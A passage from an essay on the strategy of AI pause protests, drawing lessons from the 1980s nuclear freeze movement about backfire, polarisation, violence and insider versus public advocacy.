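Governments have already begun to respond to the alarm with statements. On the day of the September protest at Downing Street, Louise Haigh, the prime minister's deputy, told a trade union congress that the government must "heed the warnings" and was "ready to work with international partners". Two days later, IBTimes UK's *King Charles Meets AI Leaders, Saying Humanity Is 'Anxiously' Seeking Reassurance* (2026) reported that the king had asked AI leaders to reassure the public.

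Reagan told protesters in 1982 that he was with them, and he didn't have to give up any weapons to say so. An AI company can likewise win goodwill by warning about extinction without having to stop building its next model. Some sceptics quoted by Foot suspect that the warnings themselves are marketing.

Still, the words may be useful later, as Reagan's talk of abolition was to Shultz. Campaigners can quote Haigh and ask which warnings the government has heeded and what it has proposed to its partners. But a government can agree to a sentence without accepting the obligations others want to attach to it, as the Geneva statement of 1985 showed.

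### Could campaigning backfire?

The most serious objection is that warnings about AI advertise its power. A government told that AI could end humanity may conclude that it must build the technology before its rivals do. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and the letter helped start the American programme. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister who held the first international summit on AI safety in 2023, also wanted to speed up AI development in Britain. The freeze campaign may have encouraged Reagan to announce SDI.

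This objection was stronger when few people took AI seriously. A company worth more than a trillion dollars now draws more attention to AI's power than protesters can, but campaigners can still influence what people conclude from it. If they call for only one country to slow down, opponents can reply that its rival will win, as British unilateralists found. Forsberg's demand that both sides stop was much harder to attack on those grounds.

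Protest could also turn AI into a party issue. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that climate change had become polarised and that his movement must avoid this "at all costs". It may be happening already. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners that few conservatives would be comfortable with, including the Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement and Schools Drop ICE. A post on a conservative site dismissed the September protests under the title *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026). The nuclear freeze campaign began with broader support. In its first vote, it won most of the participating Massachusetts towns that had also chosen Reagan.

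New Zealand's campaign showed that having a political party's support is not always a mistake. But a pause treaty would probably need two-thirds of the US Senate, which in practice means votes from both parties, so polarisation would hurt a US pause campaign more than it hurt New Zealand's.

Threats and violence are a more immediate risk. In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from an activist said to be a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. The writer Anton Leicht argues that a popular movement risks linking serious AI safety organisations with "perceived crackpot protesters", and he expects it to muddle the policy debate with unworkable proposals.

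Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab thinks a confrontational minority can help or harm a movement's moderates. She cites Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads, as a case where it helped. The public disliked the group, but its protests drew attention to home insulation, and more moderate organisations then made progress on it. She also warns that violence can bring a whole movement down. The antinuclear cases mostly support caution. The Committee of 100's sit-downs put off the British public, and the attack on Kohl and Bush's motorcade in 1983 did not delay the missiles. AI campaigners should be especially careful because many of the experts they rely on work for the companies they are protesting against.

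Leicht and others would rather leave AI safety advocacy to insiders, who have achieved more so far. People worried about AI safety helped get testing and transparency rules into President Biden's executive order of 2023 and the European Union's AI Act, and Britain's AI Security Institute recruited researchers from the leading companies. Insiders also mattered in the Cold War, when Soviet physicists did more than any public protest to persuade Gorbachev that he could tolerate SDI.

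But those physicists were advising a leader who wanted an agreement. Insiders have less influence when the government or the companies do not want one. In 2024 safety advocates backed a fairly mild California bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and accept outside audits. The leading companies opposed it and the governor vetoed it. President Trump was able to rescind Biden's order by himself because Congress had not put it into law. Public support would not have guaranteed a law, but Congress is unlikely to pass one over such well-funded opposition unless voters are asking for it.
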